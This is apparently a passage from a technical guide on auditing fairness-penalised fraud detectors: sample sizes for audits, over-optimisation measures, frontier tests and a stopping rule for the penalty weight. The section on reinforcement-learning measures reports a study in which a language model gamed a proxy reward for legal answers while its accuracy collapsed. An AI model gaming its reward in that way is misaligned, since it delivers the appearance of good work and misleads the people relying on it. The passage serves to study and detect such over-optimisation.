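The developer should compute the same gap on the training data, on held-out data and on cases from a later period. If the gap is small in training and large on held-out data, the detector has overfitted. If it is small on held-out data and large later, the population or the way people record data about it has probably changed.

The invented sweep passes the first comparison but does badly on the second. Among next year's applicants, the gap grows from 0.4 points to 1.6 at λ = 10, but only from 1.6 to 1.9 at λ = 1. The lasting gap is therefore just 0.3 points smaller with the larger penalty, and the detector misses 80 more frauds. It is also important to score the unpenalised detector on the same later cases, a comparison missing from Amsterdam's published results.

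A single measurement of fairness can be unstable. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) recomputed the fairness of one trained model on repeated random samples of 1,000 people, without changing the model, and found that the results varied widely. They propose calculating the worst fairness gap that could occur in any population within a chosen distance of the observed one. This is useful when no later data exist yet, but two of the method's assumptions matter for detectors. It assumes that the labels are correct and that the share of true cases in each group stays fixed, so it does not cover a change in base rates.

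A lottery would pass this test too, so a gap that stays closed says little about detection.

### Audit a random sample, including people with no flag

An audit replaces the recorded labels with carefully checked ones. The organisation randomly samples both flagged and unflagged people, and investigators determine whether each is a true case. The investigators don't know the person's score, whether the detector flagged them or, where possible, which group they belong to. The flagged sample gives the detector's precision, and the unflagged sample shows how many cases it misses, which checking only flagged people cannot show.

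To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the sample needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people. A precision of around 50%, estimated to within five points, takes 385 investigations. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, use Hoeffding's inequality among other methods. It makes no assumption about *p* and holds for samples of any size, but it would require 738.

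Comparing two detectors takes more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a precision of 62% at λ = 1 and 54% at λ = 10, the organisation would need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.62\times0.38+0.54\times0.46)}{(0.62-0.54)^2} \approx 593$$

flagged people from each detector. But the two detectors agree about many people, and checking those people reveals nothing about the difference between them. Suppose the detectors share 800 flags and each has 200 of its own. If 120 of the flags unique to λ = 1 are frauds and only 40 of those unique to λ = 10 are, the rates to compare are 60% and 20%. The same formula then gives about 20 people from each set. It is only approximate for such small samples, so 30 would be safer, but the saving is still enormous.

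Auditing unflagged people takes more investigations than auditing flagged people because so few of them are true cases. At λ = 1, the 19,000 unflagged people include 780 frauds, or 4.1%. Estimating that share to within one point takes about 1,500 investigations, which exceeds the organisation's normal capacity, and the estimate could still be off by 190 frauds. About 1,440 of the people investigated would be innocent. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed frauds are more likely, reduces the number of investigations needed if the developer corrects for the uneven sampling.

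Small errors by the auditors can change the estimate substantially. If they wrongly judge 1% of the innocent unflagged people to be frauds, they add about 180 to the estimated 780. Auditors who share the prejudices of the people who made the original records will reproduce the original bias. In some settings, no audit can establish the truth, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

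### Two measures from reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems to choose actions that earn a numerical reward, have developed ways to measure over-optimisation directly. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated agents on a proxy reward while tracking the true reward. They define the normalised drop height as the amount of true reward lost between its peak and the end of optimisation. For a sweep of λ, the equivalent is

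$$\text{drop height} = \max_\lambda J(\lambda) - J(\lambda_{\max})$$

where *J* is the real goal, rescaled so that the worst possible detector gets 0 and the best possible gets 1, and λ<sub>max</sub> is the largest weight tried. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round.) Karwowski and colleagues found a drop in 19.3% of their experiments.

The invented sweep has more frauds than flags, so precision can range from 0% to 100%. If the real goal is to find as many frauds as possible, the drop height is therefore 0.62 − 0.24 = 0.38. Stopping at λ = 10 would reduce it to 0.08.

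The other measure is the rolling correlation between the proxy and the true reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model to answer legal questions using a proxy reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy reward rose steadily while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving answers in the required form. They computed the correlation over a moving window of 128 responses. The correlation should be close to 1 when the proxy is working, but it stayed near zero and ended at −0.02.

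A single response has both a proxy reward and a true reward, but a flag-rate gap belongs to a whole detector. To use the measure on λ, the developer has to correlate results across trained detectors, with the reduction in the gap as the proxy. Taking three neighbouring values of λ at a time gives these correlations with audited precision:

| Window | Correlation |
|---|---|
| λ = 0, 0.1 and 1 | +1.00 |
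| λ = 0.1, 1 and 10 | −0.62 |
| λ = 1, 10 and 100 | −0.82 |

The correlation changes sign where precision begins to fall. But three points can easily produce a strong correlation by chance, so a real analysis would need several runs at each λ. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of a decline, so a trivial but steady one would give −1.

Both measures require knowing the value of the real goal at every λ, which in practice means auditing every detector. Drop height also requires knowing the best and worst possible results. If the organisation values equal flag rates for their own sake, *J* should include them as well as detection.

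Karwowski and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that does not require knowing the true reward. Training stops when the proxy improves too little for each unit of change in behaviour, and the cut-off depends on how far the proxy and the true reward could diverge. The rule prevented every drop in true reward in their experiments but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It also needs an upper limit on the divergence, and for a fairness metric the obvious way to estimate that limit is another audit.

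### Is the detector on the trade-off frontier?

If a detector is below the trade-off frontier, another detector could do better on detection or fairness without doing worse on the other. This is hard to check because a finite sample gives only an imprecise estimate of the frontier.

Taufiq and colleagues estimate the smallest gap achievable at each level of accuracy by training one network that takes the penalty weight λ as an input, instead of a separate model for each value. They then use held-out data to put a confidence interval around that estimate. A detector whose gap is above the interval probably has a larger gap than it needs to at that accuracy, while one inside it may only look worse by chance. In their experiments, 45% of the models from an adversarial method were above the interval, as were 14% and 33% of those trained with two different fairness penalties. The upper end of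 the interval is valid even if the network is poorly trained, but the lower end depends on how close the network comes to the smallest achievable gap. The researchers estimate that distance by training a few extra models.

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for one existing detector instead. The analyst starts by assuming that the detector cannot be made fairer without becoming less accurate for some group. The analyst then splits the data, using one part to find a promising alternative and the other to test whether it is better on every measure. Because a single split could be lucky, the analyst repeats this several times and rejects the assumption only if the median *p*-value is below half the usual threshold. Auerbach and colleagues prove that combining splits makes it harder to get a false result by reporting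 only the best one. They applied the test to the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied, and found that it could be made much fairer with no loss of accuracy.

The analyst can restrict the search to permissible detectors, such as those that ignore group membership. If the test finds no improvement, that may only mean the search was poor.

In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Liu and Molinari (2024) estimate the set of error rates that detectors could achieve for two groups. They can then test whether a given detector is on the frontier, meaning that no achievable detector beats it, and estimate how far it is from the fairest point. They define one detector as beating another if neither group's error rate is higher, the gap between the two rates is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller.

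Under this definition, a detector can be on the frontier even if a smaller λ would give both groups lower error rates. In the invented sweep, raising λ from 1 to 10 increases the error rate from 6.84% to 7.48% in A and from 4.76% to 5.72% in B. But the gap between the groups shrinks from 2.08 points to 1.76, so λ = 1 does not beat λ = 10. The detector with moved thresholds does beat λ = 10, with error rates of 6.68% and 5.00% and a gap of 1.68 points. If the law ruled out that detector and no other alternative existed, λ = 10 would be on the frontier despite levelling down. Frontier tests can show that a detector is wasteful, but not that the organisation has chosen a sensible point or metric.

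### A stopping rule

The tests can be combined into a rule for choosing λ:

1. Before the sweep, write down the largest gap the organisation will tolerate, the number of missed frauds it would accept for each point of gap removed, and a minimum true-positive rate for every group.
2. Raise λ from zero one step at a time, and audit the people about whom neighbouring detectors disagree.
3. Stop at the smallest λ that meets both the gap limit and the minimum rates. Stop sooner if the next step costs more than the agreed price or pushes a group below its minimum.
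4. Reject the result if a simpler permissible detector finds more frauds with a smaller gap.
5. Confirm the choice on a new random sample that includes unflagged people, and repeat the audit after deployment.

Suppose the organisation tolerates a gap of two points, accepts up to 20 more missed frauds for each point the gap narrows, and wants a true-positive rate of at least 35% in both groups. Under the rule, the developer stops at λ = 1, where the gap is 1.6 points. If the limit were one point instead, the developer would consider λ = 10, which narrows the gap by a further 1.2 points but misses 80 more frauds. That is about 67 per point, so the developer would still stop at λ = 1 and need another way to reduce the remaining gap. Moving the thresholds would close it with only four more missed frauds, but would widen the gap in true-positive rates. If the law forbids this, the organisation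 can look for better labels or features, or accept the gap.

The rule has several weaknesses. With tenfold steps, the real peak could be at 0.5 or 3 without the developer knowing. Detection may also dip at one value of λ and recover at the next, in which case the rule stops the search too soon. Choosing the best of several audited detectors favours the one with the luckiest sample, so the final check needs new cases. The agreed trade-off between detection and fairness is a value judgement that the people under investigation might reject. If the organisation has chosen the wrong fairness metric, the rule limits the damage but does not correct the mistake.

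The diagnostics can also become targets. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect answers that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, which training also rewarded. By the end of training, the score was near its ceiling and almost every answer was wrong, so it no longer distinguished good answers from bad. They conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors. In fair detection, a developer who adds within-group ranking to the objective can no longer use it as an independent check, and the same is true of any other untargeted metric once a manager sets a goal for it.

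Audits can also be gamed, though less easily. If a developer repeatedly uses the same 1,500 audited people to choose between models, the chosen models will gradually come to suit those people. A vendor whose contract depends on audited precision has a reason to influence which cases the auditors see and what they count as fraud. Each audit therefore needs a fresh random sample, drawn and checked by people who gain nothing from the result.
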